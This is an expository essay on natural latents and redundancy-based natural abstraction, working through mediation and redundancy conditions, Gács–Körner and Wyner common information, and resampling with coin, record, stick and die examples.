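# Redundancy of information across the parts of a system as a test of natural abstraction

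## Information that many parts of a system share

A natural abstraction is a concept that very different kinds of observers would arrive at because of the structure of the environment they share, not because of anything peculiar to their minds. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 podcast interview, the independent researcher John Wentworth hypothesised that many kinds of agents converge on roughly the same abstractions, that these are mostly the ones humans already use, and that they come from information that stays relevant at a distance. The same year, he proposed identifying abstractions as information that an observer can recover from many separate parts of a system. He and David Lorell have since turned the proposal into definitions and theorems.

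Wentworth gave two examples of information that can be learned from many parts of a system and used to predict many others. Someone can learn from almost any pencil that pencils usually have a graphite core inside wood, and can then predict the materials of a pencil nobody has cut open. Similarly, someone can estimate the rotation speed of a gear spinning in a gearbox by measuring how the atoms in one small patch of the metal move around the gear's centre and averaging their velocities. Any other patch would give nearly the same number, which can be used to predict the average motion of all the remaining patches. The random jitter of the atoms in a patch, by contrast, helps predict only that patch and its near neighbours.

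A gear's rotation speed is redundant only across patches that are large enough. Wentworth pictured patches of about a hundred atoms, but an iron atom at room temperature jitters at roughly 200 metres per second in any given direction, so an average over a hundred of them still errs by about 20 metres per second, which is as fast as the rim of a quick gear moves. Averaging over ten billion atoms, a speck half a micrometre across, reduces the error to a few millimetres per second. A gear contains an enormous number of such specks, so the example still works.

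The idea comes from AI alignment research, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want, though the criterion itself is not specific to AI. Wentworth told Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, that he hoped the idea would help people find recognisable concepts inside neural networks and state human values, which mostly concern things like trees and windows rather than quantum fields.

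### Measuring what two things share

Entropy measures how uncertain an observer is about a variable X, in bits: H(X) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x). A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47.

*A Visual Guide to Natural Latents*, an introductory essay, provides a pair of variables that helps explain the other quantities. A field has equal numbers of tulips, which are red and short, and sunflowers, which are yellow and tall. There are ten height classes, five that occur only among tulips and five only among sunflowers, and ten colour classes split the same way. Within each species, every combination of its height and colour classes is equally likely. X₁ is a plant's height class and X₂ is its colour class.

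Before any measurement, the colour class X₂ has an entropy of log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits. The conditional entropy H(X₂ | X₁) is the average uncertainty about X₂ that remains after measuring the height X₁. Height identifies the species, which leaves five possible colour classes and an entropy of log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. Mutual information is the reduction in entropy, I(X₁; X₂) = H(X₂) − H(X₂ | X₁), which is exactly 1 bit. It is symmetric, so colour also provides 1 bit of information about height.

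Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if their mutual information is zero once the third is known. If a gardener has already told a listener the species, Λ, the same five colour classes are equally likely before and after the listener hears the height, so I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) = 0 bits.

### Mediation and redundancy

Species is a latent, which is a variable Λ that somebody adds to a model of the observed parts instead of measuring it. Its probability distribution given those parts, P[Λ | X₁, …, Xₙ], fully specifies it. The parts, or chunks, may be patches of metal, single pencils or, as here, two properties of one plant. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) set two conditions on a latent in *Natural Latents*.

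Mediation requires that the chunks be independent of each other once the observer knows the latent:

P[X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ] = P[X₁ | Λ] · … · P[Xₙ | Λ]

Real systems satisfy this condition only roughly, so the working version allows an error of at most ε, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (how far one distribution departs from another, in bits) between the true joint distribution and the factored one. With two chunks, this reduces to I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) ≤ ε.

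Redundancy requires that an observer can work out the latent from a single chunk, whichever chunk that happens to be:

H(Λ | Xᵢ) ≤ ε for every i

This is strong redundancy. A more lenient version lets the observer use all the chunks except one. Writing X₋ᵢ for everything but chunk i, weak redundancy is

H(Λ | X₋ᵢ) ≤ ε for every i

Strong redundancy implies weak redundancy whenever there are at least two chunks, since extra evidence never raises conditional entropy. With exactly two chunks the conditions are the same, because leaving one out leaves one. With more chunks, weak redundancy can hold without strong redundancy. *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, an informal companion essay, illustrates this with dogs. The general properties of dogs include having four legs, but any particular dog may have three, so a single dog is not enough to recover them. Leaving one dog out of a large population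 hardly changes the estimate of those properties. Strong redundancy can still be achieved by using larger chunks, such as random groups of a thousand dogs.

Entropy bounds also rule out any noise in the latent. If the latent includes an irrelevant coin toss along with the species label, no measurement of the plant can recover the toss, so H(Λ | X₁) rises from 0 to 1 bit even though the latent is as informative about the plant as before. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* uses a condition that allows such noise, requiring only that any one chunk give about as much information about the latent as all of them together, or I(Λ; X₋ᵢ | Xᵢ) ≤ ε.

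A latent that satisfies mediation and redundancy over the same chunks is a natural latent. It is deterministic if each chunk fixes its value (the entropy version of redundancy), and stochastic if each chunk gives the same evidence about it as the whole system does (the version that permits the coin toss). The species label is an exact deterministic natural latent.

Mediation and redundancy are each easy to satisfy alone. A latent that always takes the same value is perfectly redundant, since there is nothing to find out, but it mediates between chunks only if they are already independent. A latent that records the height and the colour in full mediates perfectly but fails redundancy, because an observer who knows only the height still lacks 2.32 bits of the latent. To meet both conditions, a latent must contain all of the shared information and no other information.

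Often no latent meets both conditions. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* gives the example of three flips of one coin of unknown bias. The bias mediates between the flips, but a single flip gives little information about it. Any latent that a single flip determines can carry at most one bit, so it would have to be equivalent to that flip, which the other two flips do not reveal. The three flips therefore have no natural latent, even approximately. For two chunks in the exact case, Wentworth and Lorell state that a natural latent exists if and only if there are functions f₁ and f₂ such that f₁(X₁) always equals f₂(X₂) and the chunks are independent given that common value. In the flower field, both functions return the species.

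### A mediator determines every redundant latent

The central theorem is that if a latent Λ mediates between the chunks, and a latent Λ′ is redundant over the same chunks, then Λ determines Λ′, even if the two latents have unrelated origins.

For two chunks and no errors, the proof is short. Redundancy means that Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. But both are equal to Λ′, so Λ′ is independent of itself given Λ. A variable can be independent of itself only if it is constant, so each value of Λ allows only one value of Λ′.

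Wentworth and Lorell prove the approximate version with diagrams. Ordinary entropy algebra does it too, in three steps:

H(Λ′ | Λ) = H(Λ′ | Λ, X₁) + I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ)

I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ, X₂)

I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ, X₂) ≤ H(Λ′ | X₂)

The opening line splits the uncertainty about Λ′ into what X₁ would remove and what it would leave. The next adds X₂ to the evidence and applies the chain rule, and the last holds because no variable can reveal more about Λ′ than there is left to know. Dropping Λ from the first term can only increase it, so altogether

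H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ H(Λ′ | X₁) + I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X₂)

If the redundancy error is at most ε_red on each chunk and the mediation error is at most ε_med, then the right-hand side is at most ε_med + 2ε_red, which is the bound in the paper.

Wentworth and Lorell give a numerical example with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Carol flips the coin 1,000 times and notes the median, which amounts to the majority result, then flips it another 1,000 times. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The first batch determines its own median, while the second leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it. That figure is plausible because a thousand flips locate the bias to within about 0.03, so the majority is substantially uncertain only if the bias lies in a window about 0.06 wide around one half, where the uncertainty is about one bit. By the general bound,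 someone who knows the bias then has at most 2 × 0.058, or 0.12 bits, of uncertainty about the median. Keeping the terms separate, as in the inequality above, gives a tighter bound of 0 + 0 + 0.058 = 0.058 bits.

Under strong redundancy, the proven error doesn't grow when there are more than two chunks, because the argument can use any two of them. Under weak redundancy, it grows with the number of chunks, which is why Wentworth and Lorell prefer to group a long run of observations into two halves before applying the theorem.

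Suppose Λ and Λ′ are both natural latents over the same chunks. Λ mediates and Λ′ is redundant, so Λ determines Λ′. By the same argument with the roles swapped, Λ′ determines Λ. Each is therefore a relabelling of the other, or close to one when there are errors. In this sense, a set of chunks has at most one natural latent.

By the same reasoning, a natural latent is the smallest summary that accounts for everything the chunks share, because any other mediator determines it. It is also the largest body of information that an observer can get from each chunk separately, because it determines any other redundant latent. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* illustrates both properties with an example. Alice draws random green and purple lines and sends Bob a copy with only the green ones. Bob adds purple lines of his own. Carol has seen Alice's picture and wants to predict Bob's, but her memory is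 limited. She should remember the green lines and forget the rest, since any equally useful summary would have to contain the green lines.

### Translating between observers

Wentworth and Lorell developed the theorem to address a problem they trace to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, that two theories can agree on every prediction and still have quite different internal structures. Suppose Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂ but explain the connection between them with different latents, Λᴬ and Λᴮ, each of which mediates between X₁ and X₂. Wentworth and Lorell wanted to know when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's without knowing what Bob's is.

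Suppose Alice and Bob each use a latent that screens X₁ off from X₂. Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's exactly when hers is a natural latent. If hers is natural, it is redundant, meaning that it is a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone. By the theorem, a redundant latent is a function of any latent that screens X₁ off from X₂, including Bob's. Conversely, if the guarantee holds, it must hold for every such latent Bob could use. He could use X₁ itself, since X₁ trivially screens X₁ off from X₂, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₁. He could also use X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ as well, which makes it redundant.

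*A Visual Guide to Natural Latents* gives Alice the word "tulip" for plants under 1 metre tall whose flowers reflect mainly wavelengths of 650 to 750 nanometres. Bob uses "snark" for plants under 1.2 metres whose flowers reflect mainly 640 to 756 nanometres. Alice expects half the field to be tulips, and Bob expects 51% to be snarks. Both predict the field well, and the theorem lets an outsider conclude that the two words mean approximately the same thing. This doesn't make "tulip" a permanent feature of reality, since painting every tulip blue would change the data and therefore the latent.

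The guarantee holds in only one direction. If Alice's latent is natural and Bob's only mediates, hers is a function of his, but his may contain much that hers lacks. The guarantee also requires Alice and Bob to divide the world into the same chunks, since a different division can give a different natural latent or none. Their predictions must agree too. The mediation and redundancy conditions tolerate error, but according to a reply under the forum version of *Natural Latents*, the project has no proof that the result tolerates small disagreements between predictions. Even when a function from Bob's concept to Alice's exists, people may not know how to compute it.

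There is a less formal argument that human concepts must be redundant in this way. A one-megabyte image has 8 million bits, so there are 2^(2^8,000,000) ways of sorting all such images into dogs and non-dogs, and picking out the right one by brute force would take about 2^8,000,000 labelled examples. People need between one and five. They must therefore do most of the learning before they hear the word, just by looking at the world. Since no two people see the same dogs, the concept they settle on has to be recoverable from either person's sample. This seems right, but it is weaker evidence that people settle on natural latents in particular, because they also have similar nervous systems, which alone could make them sort dogs alike.

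The definitions do not settle how redundancy differs in practice from correlation, which is far more common. Two chunks can be strongly correlated even if no latent can be determined from either one alone. The definitions also do not settle whether physics guarantees redundancy. Wentworth's argument that it does relies on his Telephone Theorem, which describes what information survives over long distances in a system with only local interactions. It is also unclear how much the criterion leaves out. A reader of *Natural Latents: The Concepts* objected that no single atom of a dog reveals that it belongs to a dog, and the reply accepted that for most everyday abstractions "full strong redundancy isn't the right condition to use".

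## A coin and its faulty record: correlation without redundancy

A clerk records the result of a fair coin toss but gets it wrong 10% of the time, equally often for heads and tails. Call the coin X₁ and the record X₂. The probability that the coin lands heads and is recorded as heads is 0.45, and the same is true for tails. Each of the two possible mistakes has probability 0.05.

The coin has 1 bit of uncertainty, and knowing the record reduces it to 0.469 bits, so the mutual information is 0.531 bits. If heads counts as +1 and tails as −1, the correlation is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. That is a strong association by most standards, but no nonconstant quantity can be determined exactly both from the coin alone and from the record alone.

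### What each side can work out alone

In 1973 Péter Gács and János Körner published a paper called "Common information is far less than mutual information". In their setting, one person sees only X₁ and another sees only X₂. Each applies a function to what they see, and the two answers must always match. The Gács–Körner common information is the entropy of the most informative answer they can share:

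K(X₁; X₂) = max H(J), where J = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) with probability 1

An equation f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) that always holds is a deterministic constraint between the variables. J is then a latent with zero redundancy error, so K is the size of the largest exactly redundant latent.

We can find J by linking the possible pairs of coin and record values. Two pairs with the same coin value must have the same J, because f₁ gets the same input, and so must two pairs with the same record. So heads recorded as heads links to heads recorded as tails (same coin), which links to tails recorded as tails (same record), which links to tails recorded as heads (same coin). All four pairs are linked, so J has only one value and K is 0 bits.

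Linking can also leave separate groups. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (Karakasis and Saad, 2026) describes two camera systems that label the same objects at a road junction. One system's "car" covers what the other divides into "sedan" and "SUV". Neither system can fully reproduce the other's labels, but linking leaves three groups (light vehicles, heavy vehicles and people), and each system's label always determines the object's group.

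Redundancy can also exist with almost no correlation. Suppose two raffle tickets have random numbers from 000 to 999, except that their last digits always match. The correlation between the two numbers is about 0.0001, and a scatter plot would look like noise. But you can read the shared digit from either ticket, so K is log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits.

A better test is the maximal correlation, which is the highest correlation that can be obtained by applying a function to each variable. As Karakasis and Saad explain, for variables with finitely many values, K is positive exactly when the maximal correlation is 1. The tickets' correlation reaches 1 when only the last digit is kept. The correlation between the coin and its record stays at 0.8, since applying functions to two-valued variables can't raise their correlation.

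### The least that explains the dependence

Wyner (1975), in *The common information of two dependent random variables*, started from mediation instead. He looked for a variable W that makes X₁ and X₂ independent while carrying as little information about them as possible:

C(X₁; X₂) = min I(X₁, X₂; W), where I(X₁; X₂ | W) = 0

The coin itself would do and takes 1 bit, but a hidden coin W takes less. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are both faulty copies of W, each independently wrong with probability a. The copies disagree when exactly one is wrong, which has probability 2a(1 − a). Setting this equal to 0.1 gives a = (1 − √0.8)/2, or about 0.053.

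The coin and the record together have 1 + 0.469 = 1.469 bits of entropy. Once W is known, each still has 0.298 bits, the entropy of a 5.3% error. W therefore carries 1.469 − 2 × 0.298 = 0.873 bits about the pair, and Wyner proved that no mediator carries less.

However, W is a poor candidate for a shared concept. Someone who sees only the coin or only the record has 0.298 bits of uncertainty about W. Even someone who sees both can't always recover W, because when coin and record disagree, W is equally likely to be heads or tails.

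The figure of 0.873 has a practical meaning. Suppose a transmitter sends a long run of coin results to one receiver and the matching records to another, over one line that both receivers hear and a private line to each. The total traffic must be at least 1.469 bits per toss. To reach that minimum, the shared line must carry at least 0.873 bits per toss, and when it carries exactly that much, each private line carries 0.298.

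In *On Common Information and Related Characteristics of Correlated Information Sources* (written in 1974, published in 2006), Ahlswede and Körner objected to Wyner's name for this quantity. They argued that common information should never exceed mutual information, and Wyner's measure is never below it. They also thought it meaningless to ask which notion of common information is right, because each applies to a particular arrangement of senders and receivers.

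Natural latents involve both measures, because each corresponds to one of the two conditions. A latent with no mediation error carries at least C bits about the chunks, and a latent with no redundancy error carries at most K. Since K ≤ I(X₁; X₂) ≤ C, an exact natural latent can exist only when all three are equal. For the coin and its record, K = 0, I(X₁; X₂) = 0.531 and C = 0.873, so no exact natural latent exists.

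### When the two measures agree

Let J be the most informative shared function. Because both variables determine it, the mutual information splits into two parts:

I(X₁; X₂) = H(J) + I(X₁; X₂ | J)

K is H(J), which equals the mutual information minus the dependence that J does not explain. If J explains all of that dependence, it is a mediator that carries H(J) = I(X₁; X₂) bits. No mediator can carry less than the mutual information, so K, C and the mutual information are then equal.

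The converse also holds. Suppose that some mediator W carries only I(X₁; X₂) bits about the pair. The chain rule gives

I(X₁, X₂; W) = I(X₁; W) + I(X₂; W | X₁)

The term I(X₁; W) is at least I(X₁; X₂), because X₁ is informative about X₂ only through W. The last term must therefore be zero, which means the record adds nothing about W once the coin is known. By symmetry, the reverse also holds. So in every possible pair, the coin value and the record value give the same probabilities for W. Because the pairs in a group are linked, those probabilities are the same throughout the group, and W can't carry more than H(J) bits about the pair. Then K is at least I(X₁; X₂), and since it can't be larger, the two are equal. Ahlswede and Körner, who proved this, called it "somewhat surprising" that Wyner's measure can't equal the mutual information unless the Gács–Körner measure does too.

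This proof assumes that W satisfies mediation and the exact form of stochastic redundancy. An exact natural latent, deterministic or stochastic, therefore exists if and only if K = I(X₁; X₂) = C. In the flower field, all three quantities equal 1 bit.

A pair can have some exact redundancy and still have no exact natural latent. Suppose that at each toss somebody picks red or blue at random and stamps that colour on both the coin and the record. K rises to 1 bit, because both now show the colour, but the mutual information rises to 1.531 bits and C to 1.873. The colour is perfectly redundant but independent of the toss, so it leaves 0.531 bits of dependence unexplained.

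### Resampling the coin and the record

Wentworth used a coin and its record to illustrate resampling, which means discarding a variable's value and drawing a new one from its distribution given the other variables. If the record is perfect and shows heads, resampling the coin gives heads, and resampling the record then gives heads again. Each variable stores the result while the other is redrawn, so the outcome of the original toss survives any number of rounds.

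With a 10% error rate, each redraw differs from the value it is drawn from one time in ten, which multiplies the correlation with the original toss by 0.8. The original record has a correlation of 0.8 with that toss. The first redrawn coin has a correlation of 0.64 and matches the toss 82% of the time, and the record redrawn from that coin has a correlation of 0.512. After ten redraws the correlation is 0.086, so the newest value matches the original toss 54% of the time and carries about 0.005 bits of information about it.

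If the coin and record also have matching colour stamps, the colour survives but the result of the toss is lost. In general, only the value of the deterministic constraints survives for ever, which is the Gács–Körner shared function.

Resampling removes the rest at a speed that depends on the clerk's error rate. The correlation halves about every three redraws at a 10% error rate, and about every 350,000 redraws if the clerk makes one mistake in a million, but K is zero in both cases.

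### Is zero too strict?

Ahlswede and Körner acknowledged that K can seem unsatisfactory because it depends only on which pairs are impossible, not on how probable the others are. If the record can make each kind of mistake, however rarely, K drops from 1 bit to zero. The other measures change gradually, as the following table shows. All amounts are in bits except the correlation.

| Error rate of the record | Correlation | Gács–Körner K | Mutual information | Wyner C | Uncertainty about the coin given the record |
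|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 0 | 0.919 | 0.990 | 0.081 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0 | 0.531 | 0.873 | 0.469 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The same problem arises for two quantities with a joint normal distribution, such as noisy readings from two thermometers, which have K = 0 unless they are perfectly correlated. At a correlation of 0.8 they share 0.737 bits of mutual information, and the formula in *On Wyner's Common Information in the Gaussian Case* (2019) gives C = 1.585 bits. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices*, an essay on the same framework, describes exact natural latents as "measure-zero objects", meaning that a distribution picked at random would have essentially no chance of having one.

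Wentworth and Lorell accept that the interesting natural latents in practice are usually approximate, and allowing for error answers the objection about the sudden jump. If the latent is the coin itself, it mediates exactly and the coin determines it, so the only error is the uncertainty about the coin that the record leaves, shown in the last column of the table. At a 1% error rate this is 0.081 bits, so the coin is a fairly good approximate natural latent. At one mistake in a million it is about 0.00002 bits.

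Tolerating error doesn't help much with the 10% record, though. The coin as a latent misses redundancy by 0.469 bits, nearly half of its content. Wyner's W misses it by 0.298 bits on each side, and a constant latent misses mediation by 0.531 bits. It seems right that no latent qualifies for this record. Anyone relying on the record alone would be wrong about the toss one time in ten, so the record doesn't determine the toss, even though the two are highly correlated. The definitions set no threshold for ε, however, so somebody still has to decide whether the 1% record is good enough.

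Not every relaxation of the Gács–Körner measure helps. *Gács-Körner Common Information Variational Autoencoder* (Kleinman, Achille and colleagues) proposes one that a neural network can estimate from samples. It allows W to be random, provided that X₁ and X₂ always give the same probabilities for it. Applied exactly, it still gives zero for the coin and its record. The record's errors make all four combinations of the two possible, so the probabilities for W must be the same whatever the coin and the record show.

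### Many records of one toss

Now suppose several clerks record the same toss, each wrong 10% of the time and independently of the others. The majority of three records is wrong 2.8% of the time, since that takes two or three mistakes: 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028. The majority of five is wrong 0.86% of the time, and the majority of eleven 0.03%. With twenty-one records, the error rate is about 1.4 in a million.

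Each record still leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the toss, so strong redundancy over single records fails however many there are. Weak redundancy improves rapidly as records are added. If one of twelve records is removed, the other eleven together leave at most 0.004 bits of uncertainty. Strong redundancy also improves if the chunks are larger. If twenty-two records are divided into two batches of eleven, either batch determines the toss to within 0.004 bits, and the batches are exactly independent given the toss. The toss is then a very good approximate natural latent over the two batches, though K between them is still exactly zero, because every combination of records remains possible.

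That is much better than the 0.058 bits left over in Carol's two batches of 1,000 flips, because the clerks' accuracy is fixed at nine in ten, while her coin could be almost fair.

More tosses with one record each don't have this effect. Suppose Alice sees a thousand coins and Bob sees one faulty record of each. *Chain Independence and Common Information* (Makarychev and Makarychev, 2012) gives a new proof of Gács and Körner's result that long sequences like these provide no extractable common information unless a single pair already has a deterministic constraint. Repetition doesn't raise the maximal correlation either. If Alice and Bob must each produce a fair bit without talking, they can agree at most 90% of the time, which they can already do by using the first coin and its record.

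The clerks' mistakes must also be independent. Suppose that the clerks all copy from one ledger, which is itself wrong about the toss 10% of the time. A thousand records will agree perfectly, and their majority will still be wrong 10% of the time. The exact natural latent of these records is the ledger entry, not the toss.

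## A thousand rolls of a die: finding shared information by resampling

One clerk's record of a coin toss is unreliable, but any large batch of independent records determines the result almost exactly. In the same way, repeated measurements closely determine a length, and repeated rolls of a loaded die closely determine its bias. Wentworth's 2022 essay *Abstractions as Redundant Information* defines redundancy by resampling and analyses the measurement example. With only a coin and one record, repeated resampling either preserves information forever or loses it at a rate that depends on the clerk's accuracy. A system with many chunks can keep information for a very long time and still eventually lose it, so someone has to decide how long information must last to count as redundant.

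### Redrawing one value at a time

The procedure needs a set of chunks X₁, …, Xₙ and a joint probability distribution over them.

1. Draw a starting value for every chunk from the joint distribution, and call the whole set X⁰.
2. Pick one chunk at random and throw away its value.
3. Draw a new value for that chunk from its distribution given the current values of all the others.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, then work out how much the final values still reveal about X⁰.

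If the chunk picked at step t is chunk i, the probability that it takes the new value x′ is

P[Xᵢᵗ = x′ | Xᵗ⁻¹ = x] = P[Xᵢ = x′ | X₋ᵢ = x₋ᵢ]

and every other chunk keeps its value. The left side describes the resampling process, while the right side comes from the original model of the system. A redraw doesn't change the joint distribution, because the other chunks stay as they were and the new value has the correct distribution given them. So at any step Xᵗ, taken alone, is a typical state of the system. What changes is its mutual information with X⁰, and the redundant information is whatever part of that never disappears.

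Wentworth's first illustration was a collection of human genomes. At a site where all the other genomes have the same letter, the redrawn genome gets that letter too. Where 10% of them have a mutation, the redrawn genome gets it with a probability of about 10%. Redrawing every genome a few times preserves the sites where everyone agrees and keeps the mutation at roughly 10%, but erases the information about who originally carried it.

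Statisticians call this procedure Markov chain Monte Carlo and use it to sample from distributions that are too complicated to sample directly. Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, identify Wentworth's version as essentially Gibbs sampling, which redraws each variable given the rest. A statistician starts from arbitrary values and runs the chain until those values no longer matter. The number of steps this takes is the mixing time, which statisticians want to be short. Wentworth is interested in the information that makes it long, because many parts of the system share that information.

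If every combination of values has nonzero probability, a finite chain eventually loses all information about its start. But the time this takes grows with the number of variables, often exponentially, so a large system can retain information for longer than anyone could run the chain. Wentworth therefore worked with infinitely large models, where the loss may never happen.

Redrawing one chunk at a time makes the test too lenient in some systems. The appendix *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions* in *Natural Abstractions* gives the example of a list of unrelated variables in which each one appears exactly twice. Whenever one copy is redrawn, the other determines its value, so every value survives indefinitely and all of the information counts as redundant, although each item is in only two places. Three bits with an even sum also survive intact, since any two determine the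 third. The appendix recommends looking for information that survives when several variables are redrawn together. It gives no principled way to choose how many, and calls this a new question for the theory.

### Ten thousand measurements of one stick

Someone measures a stick N times. The stick has length L, and each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. There is enough data that the person's prior beliefs about L don't matter. Wentworth simplified the procedure by redrawing in a fixed order. Each round redraws L given all the measurements, then redraws all the measurements given the new L.

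Given the measurements, L is normally distributed around their average with a standard deviation of σ/√N, so the new L is typically about that far from the old average. The average of the new measurements is off from the new L by the same typical amount. Independent errors add in squares, so one round moves the average by about

√(σ²/N + σ²/N) = σ√(2/N)

The rounds are also independent of each other, and the average moves up as often as down, so after T rounds it has drifted by about σ√(2T/N).

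Suppose σ = 1 cm and N = 10,000. The original average is accurate to about 0.1 mm. One round moves it by 0.14 mm, and after 100 rounds the drift is 0.14σ, or 1.4 mm. After 10,000 rounds it is 1.41σ, or 1.4 cm, which is larger than the error of a single measurement. The average of m fresh measurements misses L by σ/√m, so after T rounds the chain estimates the original average as well as N/(2T) measurements would. That is 50 measurements after 100 rounds and half a measurement after 10,000.

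Whether the chain preserves the length therefore depends on whether N or T grows faster. If T stays fixed while N goes to infinity, the drift goes to zero and the chain preserves the length. If N stays fixed while T goes to infinity, the drift grows without limit and the chain loses all information about the length. If T and N stay equal as they grow, the drift is 1.41σ at every size, and the chain keeps only a little information about the length.

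Wentworth knew that his definition left this open. He wrote that he would handle the subtleties of the limits "mainly by ignoring them and hoping a mathematician comes along". In practice, he suggested treating information as conserved if it takes a long time to disappear, which for the stick means a number of rounds comparable to N. That is sensible, but it makes conservation a matter of degree, like the error ε in the definition of a natural latent. His theorems about conserved information, however, concern the state of the chain after infinitely many steps, so they require the limits to be settled.

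Leon Lang, who co-wrote *Natural Abstractions*, described a dilemma in a comment under Wentworth's essay. If the number of variables is finite, no information survives repeated resampling. If it is infinite from the start, the surviving information may well be infinite, and then there is no reason to expect a small summary of it. The stick example suggests that the second problem is less serious than it sounds. Infinitely many measurements determine the stick's length to infinitely many decimal places, which is an infinite amount of information, but the length is still one number. Lang was right, though, that Wentworth's theorem assumes a summary of the conserved information and doesn't prove that a small one exists in any realistic system.

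The appendix to *Natural Abstractions* proposes a way to fill the gap. The first step is to check whether, for each starting state, the chain's distribution after t steps converges as t grows. If it does, F denotes the limit. The remaining steps are to prove that a redraw never changes F, and that any other quantity that redraws leave unchanged is a function of F.

There is little experimental evidence. According to the appendix, Wentworth and Jeffery Andrade tried to compute natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple simulated world of cells on a grid, and it basically didn't work. Wentworth had better results with a network that generates images. He had written up neither experiment when the appendix appeared in 2023, so it is hard to give them much weight. The appendix suggests training a model on images of handwritten digits, redrawing one image pixel by pixel for a long time,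 and checking what remains. If an image of a seven still shows a seven in roughly the same handwriting, that would be good evidence that resampling finds the kind of information people care about.

### One roll, 999 rolls and two halves

A die of unknown bias has six probabilities, one for each face. Given these probabilities, the rolls are independent, so the bias mediates between them exactly. How redundant the information about the bias is depends on how many rolls the observer can see.

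Suppose that, before any rolls, every set of six probabilities is equally likely. A single roll then provides about 0.5 bits of information about the die's bias, and a thousand rolls provide about 17.7 bits. Any 999 of the thousand provide all but 0.004 bits of that. If each roll is a separate part, weak redundancy therefore holds very well, but strong redundancy fails badly. If the parts are instead the first 500 rolls and the last 500, each provides about 15.2 of the 17.7 bits, so strong redundancy holds fairly well.

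An example with coin flips shows how much using two halves improves Wentworth and Lorell's error bound, which grows with the number of chunks. Suppose the latent is the majority result of 1,000 flips of a coin whose bias is equally likely to be any value. Someone who sees 999 of the flips is unsure of the majority only if the last flip decides it, which happens one time in a thousand, so the average uncertainty is 0.001 bits. But a bound that adds up a thousand such errors comes to one bit, which is all the information the majority contains. With two halves of 500 flips, either half leaves about 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the other half's majority, and there are only two errors to add.

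The bias in these examples has to be slightly uncertain. Wentworth and Lorell point out in an earlier essay, *Natural Latents: The Math*, that the exact frequencies of the faces in a thousand rolls are not a natural latent. Someone who knows the exact frequencies and 999 of the rolls can work out the remaining roll by seeing which face is missing from the count. So the rolls are not independent given the frequencies, and 999 rolls don't determine the frequencies. A bias drawn at random from its distribution given the rolls avoids this problem. For a fair die, the drawn probability of each face differs from its observed frequency by about 0.012, and one roll changes that frequency by only 0.001, so the noise hides the effect of any single roll.

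### How precisely two batches agree

Carol's redundancy error of 0.058 bits, for two batches of 1,000 coin flips, is an average over the possible results of the second batch. Every bias is equally likely, so every number of heads from 0 to 1,000 is equally likely. If the second batch has exactly 500 heads, the first batch is as likely to have a majority of heads as of tails, so the uncertainty about its majority is 1 bit. With 522 heads, the first batch has a heads majority with a probability of about 84%, which leaves 0.63 bits of uncertainty. With 600 heads, there is almost no uncertainty.

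Wentworth and Lorell admitted in the earlier essay that their rough check was more accurate than its method justified. It counted one full bit of uncertainty in a window 0.06 wide, but the uncertainty is spread over a wider range and is below one bit almost everywhere in it. The width of that range shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the batch size, so with 100,000 flips in each batch the error would be about 0.006 bits.

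The majority illustrates the theorem well but is not a natural latent, because it leaves out most of the information the batches share. Two batches of 1,000 flips have about 3.9 bits of mutual information, and the majority accounts for less than one. The essay *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, which considers two runs of 1,000 die rolls, uses the die's bias "to reasonable precision" as the latent. One way to do this for the coin is to divide the scale from 0 to 1 into equal ranges and use the range containing the first batch's share of heads as the latent. The table shows the results, in bits, as the ranges get narrower.

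| Number of ranges | Uncertainty left by the second batch | Dependence between batches left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (the majority) | 0.06 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 0.21 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 1.0 |

Narrower ranges explain more of the dependence, but the right range is harder to identify from the second batch, because a share of heads near a boundary in the first batch can easily fall on the other side in the second.

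If the latent is a coin's exact bias, it mediates perfectly, but the stochastic redundancy error stays at half a bit however large the batches are. That error is the difference between the information both batches give about the bias and the information one gives. Adding a second batch of the same size narrows the estimate of the bias by a factor of √2, which adds half a bit of information. A die has five free probabilities, so each half of the thousand rolls falls short by 2.5 bits. The missing fraction shrinks as the batches grow, because both batches together give about 4.9 bits with 1,000 flips in each and about 9.9 bits with a million. The bias is therefore an approximate natural latent in the sense that each large batch gives nearly all the information about it that both give.

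### Averages that no single person reveals

A reader of *Natural Latents: The Math* raised the problem of statistical differences between groups. Social scientists might find that women are nicer than men on average, but you can't learn this from meeting one woman and one man. The redundancy condition, which the essay called insensitivity, therefore seemed to allow only universal generalisations, such as facts about anatomy.

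Wentworth replied that the condition allows this kind of average. In a large sample of people, about half of them men and half women, dropping any one person hardly changes the average niceness of either group, so the condition can hold even if individuals vary a great deal. He added that the reader would have been right about the strongest version of the condition, which requires a single person to be enough, and that the main benefit of that version is much smaller errors. The reader conceded that he had wrongly extrapolated from the simplified version with two chunks.

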